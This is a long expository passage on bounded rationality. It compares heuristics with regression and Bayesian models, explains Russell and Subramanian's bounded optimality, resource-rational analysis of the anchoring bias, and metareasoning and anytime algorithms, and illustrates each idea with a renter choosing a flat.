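Regression has the same problem as the separate averages. It has to estimate a weight for every cue, and in a small sample these weights partly reflect chance, which is called overfitting. Tallying needs only the direction of each cue, and a few cases are often enough to learn that. If a cue is right 80% of the time, the renter has an 80% chance of getting its direction right after one past comparison. By Şimşek and Buckmann's formula, she will then decide a new case correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After three comparisons this rises to 74%, and it can never exceed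 80%.

Even the order of the cues can overfit. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test on 83 German cities with nine cues for population. Researchers tried every order of the cues on half the cities and found the most accurate one. On the other half, that order predicted worse than simply ordering the cues by validity, which ignores how they overlap.

If heuristics succeed because samples are small, that success should disappear with larger samples. Parpart, Jones and Love tested this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), using one of Czerlinski's data sets, which contained 22 houses and ten cues to their prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100.

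### Scarce data and scarce computation

The argument so far depends on the renter's limited experience of flats, not on any shortage of computing power. A computer can fit a regression to 22 houses in a fraction of a second, and a faster computer would produce the same unreliable weights.

Another argument for heuristics is that looking facts up and combining them takes effort, even when every fact is available and exact. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, studied a choice between seven gambles, each with four possible outcomes. The chooser knows the probabilities, but the 28 payoffs are hidden and uncovering each one carries a penalty. The researchers used a learning algorithm to approximate the best policy for uncovering them.

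For prizes of at most 25 cents, the policy depended on the probabilities of the outcomes. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the policy was a version of take-the-best that compared the gambles only on that outcome. When the outcomes were about equally likely, the policy usually chose at random. Sometimes it instead combined take-the-best with satisficing, by uncovering payoffs for the most likely outcome and stopping at the first that was high enough. For these prizes, the policy uncovered 4.3 payoffs on average and obtained 87% of the best expected reward. For prizes of up to $9.99, it uncovered an average of 24.3 payoffs and obtained 99%.

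Ignoring information never made these choices more accurate. It made them cheaper, and that was worth the loss only when little was at stake.

The two arguments can apply to the same decision. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a procedure that Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed for patients admitted with heart attacks. A patient whose systolic blood pressure has fallen to 91 or below in the first 24 hours is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient aged 62 or under is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if the heart is beating abnormally fast. Asking at most three questions saves time at the bedside, and the procedure classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods did. Finding the right questions may take a lot of computation, but this can happen long before the patient arrives.

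Finding the best order of cues can also require more data or computing power than is available. If each of k cues can point either way, there are 2ᵏ × k! possible versions of take-the-best, or about 3.7 billion for ten cues, and finding the one that best fits past cases is NP-hard. Ordering the cues by validity avoids this search and, as the German cities example shows, may also predict better.

### The Bayesian reply

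Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, concluded that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy. On this view, people would sometimes do best to use simple rules even if thinking took no time or effort. Parpart and colleagues reply that regression is the wrong comparison, because it relies too heavily on the data. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, her estimate of how likely different cue weights are before she sees any data, and then revises it. If the prior is strong, she needs a lot of data to change it much.

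They prove that one such prior produces tallying when it becomes infinitely strong. Their model assumes that each cue's direction is known and that its weight is probably close to zero. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink and become more nearly equal. Only their relative sizes affect which option has the higher total, so in the limit the model makes the same choices as tallying. A second model has a prior against overlap between cues. In the limit it weights each cue by its validity alone, and if it then chooses by the strongest cue that distinguishes the options, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

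With an infinitely weak prior, both models turn into forms of regression. Parpart and colleagues tried the prior strengths in between on Czerlinski's 20 data sets, and an intermediate strength predicted best in every one. Regression also beat tallying in the first model, where both started with the correct cue directions. Some of tallying's earlier advantage had therefore come from regression getting the directions wrong.

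The two letting agencies show how an intermediate prior helps. The renter can start from the pooled average and move part of the way towards each agency's own average. With four flats from each, the best distance is 18% of the way, which lowers the error from 0.0138 to 0.0133. With 40 flats from each, it is 69%, and the error is 0.0019, compared with 0.0023 for separate averages. She gains by using what she knows about the agencies in proportion to how reliable it is.

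This refutes the claim that discarding information is the best possible policy. Take-the-best still predicted better than regression on small samples, however, and the refutation does not show that a renter could do better in practice. To find the best distance, she must have some idea how much agencies differ, and Parpart and colleagues identified the best strengths from the models' performance on the test cases, which a chooser cannot see in advance. They also accept that the intermediate models may be intractable for a brain. If so, people might use heuristics as approximations that need less computation, and the case for heuristics would rest on scarce computation after all.

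### Where the heuristics fail

Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment. Take-the-best, for example, suits environments where the later cues combined cannot outweigh an earlier one. Suppose a flat's quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues with weights 4, 2 and 1. A flat that wins on the first cue is better even if the other flat wins on both remaining cues, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. Take-the-best therefore makes the same choices as the weighted sum. Gigerenzer and colleagues call such weights non-compensatory and found them in 4 of the 20 data sets.

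With weights of 4, 3 and 2 instead, a flat that loses on the first cue can win overall by 3 + 2 = 5 against 4, but take-the-best will never choose it. The heuristic therefore does badly where several cues matter about equally and the best one often disagrees with the rest.

The number of cues also affects which rule is more accurate. Giving each of 100 flats its own pattern of yes-or-no answers takes at least seven cues. When there are too few cues to tell all the options apart, take-the-best is usually more accurate than tallying, at least with fewer than 1,000 options. Adding cues does little for take-the-best, because it seldom gets as far as using them, but it lets tallying correct mistakes caused by its first few cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that tallying makes no mistakes when every possible imperfect cue is available.

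Satisficing does worst when options are easy to compare. If a website lists 200 identical storage units with their rents, the renter can sort them by price in a second, so she has no good reason to take the first one under her limit. Artinger and colleagues find more generally that satisficing tends to fall short when the chooser knows all the options and their probabilities and can calculate the best choice. Its advantages lie in situations where she can't make that calculation. An agent with several heuristics therefore also needs a way to tell which situation it is in.

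## Judging the way an agent thinks instead of each choice

Whether a renter uses her heuristics well depends on the standard we judge her by, and no bounded agent can always plan optimally. In 1995, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian set out four standards of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They wanted a goal that designers of intelligent machines could reach, but the same standards apply to people.

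### Four standards and one deadline

Suppose a landlord rings the renter and offers her either of two flats. She has ten minutes to choose, after which both flats go to other people and she gets nothing, which is worth 0. She knows three ways of deciding:

| Procedure | Time | Average value of the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cheaper flat | 1 minute | 60 |
| Compare rent, commute and size | 8 minutes | 72 |
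| Work out every consequence of each lease | 5 hours | 85 |

In this case, the most important difference is a clause on page 14 of one lease that lets the landlord end it after six months.

Perfect rationality means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. This standard doesn't account for the time thinking takes, so a perfectly rational renter would name the better flat as soon as the landlord stopped speaking.

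An agent has calculative rationality if it eventually arrives at the choice that was rational when it began to think. The renter could meet this standard by doing the five-hour calculation, but she would identify the better flat that evening, long after someone else had taken it. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

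An agent with metalevel rationality makes each decision using the computations whose benefit most outweighs the time and effort they take. The renter would turn straight to page 14, read the clause and choose within two minutes. But she has no way of knowing that page 14 matters. Finding the most useful line of thought is often harder than the original decision, and this standard leaves out the time that search takes.

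Bounded optimality applies to the agent's program, meaning its whole way of responding to whatever comes up. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run does better on average. Suppose the renter averages 72 over decisions of this kind by comparing rent, commute and size, and no other procedure she could carry out in ten minutes averages more. Her procedure is then bounded-optimal, even if it leads her to the wrong flat today. But if she could average 76 by searching both leases for termination clauses and then comparing the rents, comparing rent, commute and size is not bounded-optimal, even if she happens to pick the better flat that way.

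### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian define the standard formally. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the environment it works in. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E. The bounded-optimal program is then

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

The formula resembles the rule for choosing the best action, but it ranges over programs instead of actions. V already accounts for delay, since a program that answers too late gets only the value of a late answer.

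Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one has an expected score under tournament conditions that no other can beat. The computer can run that program, since the set includes only programs it can run. Perfect rationality has no such guarantee. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move in principle, but it would run out of time in every game.

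The argument shows that a best program exists but gives no way to find it. Russell and Subramanian find it for a simple kind of machine, which has a list of decision procedures with the running time and quality of each. If the deadline is fixed, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, which for the renter is the eight-minute comparison. If there is no deadline but each minute takes the same number of points off the result, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after that deduction. At 1 point per minute, the comparison is worth 72 − 8 = 64 and taking the cheaper flat is worth 59. At 2 points per minute, they are worth 56 and 58, so she should take the cheaper flat.

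When a deadline is uncertain, it can be worth running several procedures in turn. Suppose the landlord will ring back within ten minutes, with every moment equally likely, and the renter must give the best answer she has by then. If she starts with the comparison, she will have an answer only if he rings in the last two minutes, so she can expect 0.2 × 72 = 14.4. Settling on the cheaper flat takes one minute, so she can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54. If she settles first and then makes the comparison, she can expect 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 72 = 55.2. Russell and Subramanian prove that an agent never loses by running its procedures in order of increasing quality. They also simulated a mail-sorting machine that must read each postcode before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single one.

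They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with more complex programs, so they also define a looser version. A program meets the looser version if it would do as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. One such program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for any particular pattern of deadlines, as long as it receives a signal when it has to stop.

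### Applying the standard to people

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, treat the human mind as the machine. The theorist specifies its limits, the environment it has adapted to and what counts as success, then works out the best program and compares its behaviour with people's. People don't need to do this calculation themselves. The environment that shaped the mind may also differ from the laboratory. Lewis and colleagues cite John Anderson and Lael Schooler's analysis of forgetting. In everyday life, the longer ago we learned something, the less likely we are to need it, so a memory that lets old items fade can work well there and still do badly in an experiment.

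*Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) describes a test by Lewis and his collaborators. Participants read rows of six four-letter strings and reported whether any string was not a word. Three payment schemes rewarded speed and penalised mistakes in different proportions. The researchers took the delays in the visual and motor systems from earlier research. This left two unknown thresholds: how much evidence a reader gathers before moving on to the next string, and how much before giving an answer. They calculated the best thresholds for each payment scheme, and the resulting program behaved much like the participants in all three. Versions without the human delays matched people less well. The match is good evidence because the researchers did not choose the delays to fit the results.

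Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to single decisions and judgements. Let H_B be the set of heuristics that a brain B can carry out. The resource-rational heuristic is

h* = argmax over h in H_B of E[u(result)] − E[cost]

E stands for the expected value, and u(result) is the utility of the decision or belief that the heuristic produces. The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and attention spent on one decision cannot be spent on others. In 1961 the economist George Stigler proposed that shoppers weigh the cost of gathering prices against the savings. Lieder and Griffiths add the cost of thinking about the prices. They also suppose that evolution and learning have usually found a good heuristic already, so the shopper does not have to solve the formula. Because her experience is limited, they expect her heuristic to suit the range of environments consistent with that experience, rather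 than the particular one she is in.

Lieder, Frederick Callaway and Griffiths published a book on the approach, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, in February 2026. Its distributor, Ingram Academic, says it presents a formal framework, tools for applying it, and ways to improve people's decisions as well as explain them. Lieder and Griffiths had argued in 2020 for teaching people heuristics that suit their resources instead of the rules of logic and probability. They warned that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. IEEE ProComm's review of the book recommends designing environments that let people decide well with the resources they have, instead of asking them to think harder.

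### Explaining the anchoring bias

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the anchoring bias, in which people's estimates tend to stay too close to the number they started from. A renter who sees a flat advertised at 1,200 a month, for example, may overestimate what similar flats cost. Psychologists usually took this bias as a sign that people think too little. Lieder and Griffiths use it to illustrate resource-rational analysis, which has five steps.

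The theorist first describes the problem and its ideal solution. Here the renter wants to estimate the usual rent from everything she knows, and the ideal solution is a Bayesian estimate. Next, the theorist specifies which computations the mind might use and how much time and effort they take. In the model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the mind repeatedly proposes a change to its current guess and accepts or rejects it partly at random. The rule for accepting changes ensures that enough proposals would lead to the Bayesian answer.

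The third step is to find the best trade-off between accuracy and cost. In a simplified version of the model, the renter's starting numbers are typically 200 away from the Bayesian estimate, and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining gap on average. If each unit of error costs her 1 and each adjustment costs her 12, she should choose the number of adjustments n that minimises

200 × 0.75ⁿ + 12n

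The fifth adjustment reduces the error by about 16, which is worth the cost, but a sixth would reduce it by only 12 × 0.99, or just under 12. She should therefore stop after five. The best number changes with the costs:

| Situation | Best number of adjustments | Average error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Costs as above | 5 | 47 |
| Each adjustment costs twice as much | 3 | 84 |
| Each unit of error costs twice as much | 8 | 20 |

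She does not know how far a starting number is from the right answer, since otherwise she could correct it at once. So she makes five adjustments whatever the number is, which leaves about 24% of the gap. An advertised rent that is 400 too high will make her estimate about 95 too high, and one that is 100 too high will make it about 24 too high.

The fourth step is to compare these predictions with what people do. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman reported experiments in 2018 in which they separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less from the starting number when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This was true whether they had thought of the number themselves or the experimenters had provided it. In the fifth step, the theorist revises the assumptions if the model fits badly, or stops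 if it fits well enough.

These results show that people respond to both costs in the right direction, but not that they stop at the best point, since someone who always made two adjustments too few would respond in the same way. The calculation also takes the starting number as given, so a cost for each adjustment explains why people stop early but not why they start from a number they know is irrelevant. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, that number came from spinning a wheel, and it still influenced people's guesses about how many African countries belonged to the United Nations.

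### Whether resource rationality is the right standard

Gigerenzer rejects theories of this kind, which he calls optimisation under constraints. Icard reports him as saying that the heuristics people use are probably not optimal, and that people often do worse when they attempt a supposedly optimal method. Other critics object that these theories lead to an infinite regress. If the renter must work out how best to spend her ten minutes, she has a second problem, which may be harder than choosing a flat. She would then need to decide how long to spend on that second problem, and so on.

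Icard replies that the standard is for assessing agents from outside. He defines the value of a program as its performance at the task minus a penalty for the resources it uses, and agents don't have to calculate this value while deciding. An observer can still conclude that the renter would have done better not to deliberate at all. On this view, when Gigerenzer finds that a simple rule can beat a complex one, he is claiming that one program has a higher value than another. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt jokingly described satisficing as constrained maximisation "with only constraints and no maximization". It also fits Icard's standard if we count all programs that reach the aspiration level as equally good.

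This answers the regress as an objection to the standard, since we can rank chess programs by their results even if none of the programs could do the ranking. It does not explain how people come to have good programs, and Rich and colleagues argue that evolution faces an intractable search for them. Icard accepts that this is a serious worry for anyone who uses the theory to explain behaviour. He also concedes that the theory departs only moderately from traditional decision theory, because it still defines rationality as a kind of optimum.

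In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's paper, the philosopher Matteo Colombo questions why anyone ought to be resource-rational. Defenders of expected utility can argue, for example, that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Colombo doubts that such arguments still work once thinking takes time and effort. He also finds it unclear when a departure from the standard counts as an error. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a resource-rational mind may choose its heuristics by rough rules, so someone would have to say how close to the optimum is close enough. Icard gives a conditional answer to the first question. Given what it means for things to go well for an agent and what the agent's limits are, some ways of proceeding will serve it best. This gives a renter who wants a good flat a reason to use a better procedure,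 but it doesn't settle what she should want.

The older standard of judging each choice still has some force. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, argued that rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that we can only ask how to set the system up to do best on average. Icard disagrees. A chess player with a winning strategy has a reason to follow it, even if nobody knows what that strategy is. We can therefore say both that the renter chose the worse flat and that she had no better way to choose.

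David Thorstad makes a similar separation in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), which develops a theory of rational inquiry, covering what to think about, by what method and for how long. In his view, how we ought to inquire depends on the consequences, and we inquire rationally when we respond properly to our reasons for inquiring one way or another. The renter may therefore be rational to stop after five adjustments, even if her estimate does not fit her evidence.

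Some philosophers would not count this as a theory of epistemic rationality, the kind that concerns belief. Richard Feldman, for example, held that epistemic rationality depends only on what a person's present evidence supports, and that whether to look for more evidence is a practical or moral question. Both sides can agree that the renter's estimate is biased and that she had good reason to stop, but they disagree about whether stopping was epistemically rational or only practically rational.

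### Whether people meet the standard

Russell remarked that, with enough assumptions, people's apparent mistakes can be shown to come from a program that is well designed for human hardware. Critics see this flexibility as a weakness. Three adjustments are optimal for the renter if each costs between about 21 and 28, and making none is optimal if each costs more than 50. A theorist who can choose the cost after seeing the behaviour can therefore call almost any number of adjustments optimal. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that the claim becomes meaningless when taken to the limit, because the brain's architecture constrains everything the brain does.

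Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that theorists choose a different scarce resource for each subject, such as time for decisions, storage for memory and effort for language. They propose using a single limit for every subject, the amount of information a mental process can carry.

Lieder and Griffiths anticipated the problem and want theorists to measure the limits independently, as in the reading experiment, or at least to test a fitted model on behaviour it was not designed to explain. Icard adds that theorists often fit a single rate for converting mental effort into lost utility, and must then apply it to every program. If a loss of 12 per adjustment fits the renter's behaviour, she should make eight adjustments when the loss from errors doubles, and a different number would count against the model. Lieder and Griffiths concede that mental limits are hard to measure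 and that this can make their models hard to refute in practice.

Dobromir Rahnev argues that people fall short of the optimum even in simple tasks, such as judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the standard model of this task, a person adds up the evidence until the total passes a threshold, and researchers can calculate which threshold earns the most reward per second. Lieder and Griffiths themselves report that people gather too much evidence before answering. In other simple tasks people seem to think too little, as in the guessing experiment that Simon discussed, where they matched the frequencies of the symbols. Edward Vul and colleagues showed that such matching can be a good use of time. They calculated that a single mental simulation is enough if acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. Their model also predicts that people will choose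 the better option more consistently when the stakes rise, and experiments have found that they do. Saving time cannot explain what people do in the dots task, because they would earn more by answering sooner.

Lieder and Griffiths do not expect perfect optimality, because evolution and learning only weakly favour the best procedure when many others do almost as well. In the earlier flat-search example, a standard slightly below the ideal gave the renter almost as good a result, so she might never learn to raise it. In one set of planning experiments, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although their planning steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time.

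Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues point out that people sometimes revise their beliefs in the wrong direction. For example, people who read evidence against a strongly held view sometimes become more confident in it. Limited resources could easily explain why someone responds too weakly to evidence, but this is harder to explain. Something similar happens in perception when people lift two objects of equal weight and the smaller one feels heavier. If they expected the larger one to be heavier, a Bayesian estimate would lean towards that expectation.

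Lieder and Griffiths discuss a case where perception shifts away from what people expect. An almost vertical line looks further from vertical than it is, even though vertical lines are common. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker showed that this can happen when the brain divides its limited capacity optimally among the features it represents. Mandelbaum and colleagues doubt that this account extends to their examples. Extending it would require a separate argument for each one, especially for beliefs about politics or religion, where people may also want a particular answer to be true.

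Davis and Marcus give examples of errors with serious consequences, such as driving drunk, taking a fatal selfie and forgetting to pull the ripcord of a parachute. Fixed limits of the brain do not seem to explain ordinary forgetfulness, since people can remember far more after practising tricks such as imagining items along a familiar route. Davis and Marcus also object to the claim that confirmation bias is rational. In the studies behind this claim, the bias means testing what one's current theory predicts, which can be a sensible way to test a theory. The usual definition also covers ignoring evidence against one's beliefs, and the studies do not show that this is rational.

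Lieder and Griffiths reply that people have little to gain from accurate beliefs about matters that rarely affect their decisions, such as astronomy. This does not explain the drunk driving case. Their other reply fits it better. They expect people to do worse in new environments and rare situations, where evolution and learning have had little chance to work. Cars and phones are recent, and parachute failures are too rare and too often fatal for most people to learn from them. But this reply limits the theory to situations that people have had time to adapt to, and it does not explain the error itself.

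If limited resources cause an error, making the task easier should reduce it. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin describe such a test with children. In earlier studies, children younger than about 8 to 12 had combined what they saw with what they had learned much less well than adults, and some researchers concluded that children that young could not yet do the computation. When Bejjanki and his collaborators gave six- and seven-year-olds a simpler task, the children combined the two kinds of information as well as adults.

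## Deciding how much to think

A renter reading a lease can't know beforehand which page will matter, but she can estimate how likely another page is to change her choice and how much better off the change would leave her. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used estimates of this kind to build a theory of metareasoning, which means deciding which computations to perform, in what order, and when to stop and act. Their theory treats a computation like any other action, with a benefit, because the agent may choose better afterwards, and a drawback, because it takes time.

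*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014; first published in 2012) traces the mathematics back to Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information. In 1968, James Matheson applied the theory to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Good later used the name "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation.

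### What a piece of thinking is worth

Let b stand for what the renter believes now, and b′ for what she will believe after a computation c. EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a, given beliefs b. If she will act straight after the computation, its value is

VOC(c) = E[max over a of EU(a | b′)] − max over a of EU(a | b) − cost(c)

The first term is what she can expect from her best option once she has the result, averaged over the results she thinks possible. The second is what she can expect from her best option now.

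Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats. Flat A is worth 10 to her. Flat B's lease contains a complicated formula for heating charges. She has all the figures but has not done the calculation, and she thinks B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B averages 9, so without the calculation she would take A and get 10. If she does the calculation first, she will take B if it is worth 14 and A if B is worth only 4. Her expected result rises to (14 + 10)/2 = 12, so the calculation is worth doing if she values the time and effort it takes at less than 2.

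Now suppose the formula could give B a value of only 8 or 9.5. She would take A in either case, so doing the calculation is worth nothing to her, however curious she is about the answer.

Both versions of the sum settle a question with even odds, so each provides one bit of information, but the value of that information is 2 in one case and 0 in the other. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that an agent that always picks the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the value it could have had. Information and value agree in one special case, where the agent's task is to state probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them. Tuisov also proves that, before accounting for the resources it uses, a computation never has a negative expected value, since the agent can always ignore the result.

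### Why one step at a time is not enough

Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is worth 7 on average, and its actual value depends on the heating and the commute. Each is equally likely to add 2 to B's value or subtract 2. If the renter works out only the heating, her estimate of B rises to 9 or falls to 5, and she takes A either way. The same is true if she works out only the commute. Judged one at a time, neither calculation is worth any effort, so an agent that follows the formula above will take A without doing either.

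But if both sums turn out well, B is worth 11. Suppose she works out the heating first and drops B if the answer is bad. If the answer is good, B will be worth 11 or 7 depending on the commute, and working that out gives her (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5 on average, a gain of 0.5. The heating turns out well half the time, so the plan gains 0.25 on average. She always does the first sum and does the second half the time, an average of 1.5 sums, so the plan is worthwhile if she values the effort of each sum at less than 0.25/1.5 = 1/6. If she had to commit to both sums in advance and couldn't stop after the first, that limit would fall to 0.25/2 = 1/8.

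Hay and colleagues explain that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because it often takes more than one computation to change an agent's mind. They also prove that the rule never keeps an agent thinking when the best possible policy would stop. Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, note that the rule is optimal when computations have diminishing returns, with each improving the decision less than the one before. In the renter's case the returns increase, from nothing for the heating to 0.5 for the commute.

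### Thinking as a decision problem of its own

The remedy is to value whole sequences of computations. Hay and colleagues do this by treating deliberation as a tree of states and actions, like the one for the flat search. They call it a metalevel decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are the computations still open to it, along with the action of stopping. Each computation has a cost and leads to a new state of belief, with some chance involved because the agent doesn't know the result beforehand. Stopping pays the expected utility of whichever option then looks best. The value of a state of belief is

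V(b) = max{ max over a of EU(a | b), max over c of [Σ P(b′ | b, c) · V(b′) − cost(c)] }

The agent compares stopping now with the best way to go on thinking. If each of the renter's calculations reduces her payoff by 0.1, she can make this comparison by working backwards. After a good result on heating, stopping is worth 10 and working out the commute is worth 10.5 − 0.1 = 10.4, so she should go on. After a bad result, she should stop, which is worth 10. At the start, working out the heating is therefore worth (10.4 + 10)/2 − 0.1 = 10.1, against 10 for stopping. The difference, 0.1, is its full value of computation, which takes into account all the later thinking that a good result would make worthwhile. Tuisov shows that an agent should stop exactly when no computation has a positive full value.

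Hay and colleagues prove that, for an agent following the best policy, the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. Knowing everything about B would gain the renter 0.25 and each sum costs 0.1, so she should do at most 2.5 sums on average, and she does 1.5. The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent can simulate the uncertain one as often as it likes. A simulated success and a simulated failure cancel out, leaving the agent as unsure as before and with the same reason to continue. In rare cases the results keep cancelling out for so long that the computations cost more than the decision was worth, even under the best policy.

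Solving the metalevel process exactly is hard because there are so many possible states of belief. If a flat has twenty features, and the renter knows each to be good or bad or hasn't examined it yet, there are 3²⁰ possible states of belief, or about 3.5 billion. The seven gambles that Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths studied have 28 hidden payoffs, which would give about 23 trillion states even if each payoff could take only two values. Tuisov concludes that finding the best way to allocate computation is generally as hard as solving the original problem. Exact methods work only for small cases, according to *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021).

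The agent also cannot simplify matters by giving each question a fixed priority. Hay and colleagues show this with three options. One is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's final result. If the known option is worth 0, it is best to investigate the riskier option first. If the known option is worth 1, it is best to start with the safer one, because the agent can still take the known option if the safer one proves to be worth only 0.25. The best order therefore depends on the value of the known option, even when the two uncertain options stay the same.

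### Rules that come close

Programs that control their own thinking therefore use approximations. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, found the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but used it anyway in a program for the board game Othello. The program repeatedly carries out the computation whose benefit most outweighs the time it takes. When no computation is worth its time, the program makes the move that looks best. It skips any position whose value could not change which move looks best, just as the renter skips the sum for a flat worth 8 or 9.5.

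In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, first published in 1990, Russell (2013) reports eight games between an improved decision-theoretic search program and the standard method, alpha-beta search, set to look six moves ahead. The improved program won six games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for its opponent. Eight games are too few to show which program played better, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

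Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule, under which an agent considers any number of computations, but only about one option at a time. This would solve the renter's problem of the two sums, since both concern flat B. The benefit of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, and Callaway and colleagues used this to build a program that estimates the benefit as a weighted mixture of quantities like these. The program learns from practice which weights work best.

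They tested it on choices between two and five options, with a penalty per computation ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. After subtracting these penalties, it scored 0.654 on average, compared with 0.660 for the best possible policy. The one-step rule, which thinks too little, scored 0.60. Always thinking as long as possible scored only 0.20, because at the highest penalty a full deliberation lost more than any choice could return.

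### Having an answer ready

Estimating the value of every computation separately takes a lot of work. A coarser method is to decide only how long to run a procedure, based on how its answers usually improve with time. This requires a procedure that can stop at any moment and still give an answer. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) named such procedures anytime algorithms. An agent can also suspend and resume one with almost no overhead, and its answers improve in a regular way as it runs.

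Dean and Boddy describe a robot that classifies objects on a conveyor belt. Someone puts the objects down at irregular intervals behind a partition that hides part of the belt. The robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right. A method that needs ten seconds and gives no earlier answer fails when the belt runs fast, and can't use the extra time when the belt runs slowly.

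The renter can compare flats in the same way. She begins with a favourite and revises it as she works through the papers. Suppose that her favourite is worth 40 on average at the start, that the best she could reach is 80, and that every five minutes of comparison closes half the remaining gap:

| Minutes | Average value of her favourite | Gain from the last five minutes | Net value at 0.8 a minute | Net value at 1.6 a minute |
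|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 56 | 52 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 62 | 54 |
| 15 | 75 | 5 | 63 | 51 |
| 20 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 61.5 | 45.5 |
| 25 | 78.8 | 1.3 | 58.8 | 38.8 |

As with the adjustments to her rent estimate, she should stop when the next five minutes would gain her less than that time is worth. If a minute is worth 0.8, five minutes are worth 4, so she should stop after 15 minutes. If a minute is worth twice as much, she should stop after ten. She knows that her favourite is still improving when she stops.

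This rule works because the gains keep shrinking. If the first ten minutes of reading brought nothing and the next five brought a lot, she would stop too soon, as she did when she judged the heating and the commute separately.

The curve is also only an average. On a particular evening the papers may be unusually clear, and the renter may be nearly sure of the answer after five minutes. Eric Horvitz's thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes a program called Protos that uses such differences. It identifies the ideal moment to stop computing and act, based on how its problem-solving is progressing.

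Deciding how long to think is harder when an agent combines several anytime algorithms. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys this problem. For example, the renter may estimate her travel times and then use them to compare flats. More accurate travel times are useful only as far as they improve the comparison, so she cannot decide how long to spend on them from their accuracy alone.

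### Dividing time between decisions

An agent often has to divide its time among several decisions, a problem Dean and Boddy call deliberation scheduling. Suppose the renter has 25 minutes to choose both a flat and a removal firm. Successive five-minute blocks improve the choice of flat by 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, as in the table, and the choice of removal firm by 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. If she spends each block on the decision it improves most, she spends 15 minutes on the flat and ten on the removal firm, for a total gain of 44. Spending all 25 minutes on the flat would gain only 38.75.

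Deadlines complicate this. Suppose she must book the removal firm within the first ten minutes. If she starts with whatever gains most, she will spend those ten minutes on the flat, and the deadline will have passed by the time the removal firm is worth thinking about. Dean and Boddy's method avoids this by filling in the schedule from the end. The last 15 minutes can only go to the flat, where they bring gains of 20, 10 and 5. In the first ten minutes, another block on the flat would then add only 2.5, while blocks on the removal firm would add 6 and then 3, so she should start with the removal firm. The total is 44 again. Dean and Boddy show that with diminishing returns this method comes as close to the best schedule as one likes, provided that the blocks are short enough.

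The proof assumes that the agent knows when each decision must be made and that the decisions don't affect each other. Dean and Boddy admit that the second assumption is hard to give up. That assumption is false if the renter's choice of flat determines how large a van she needs.

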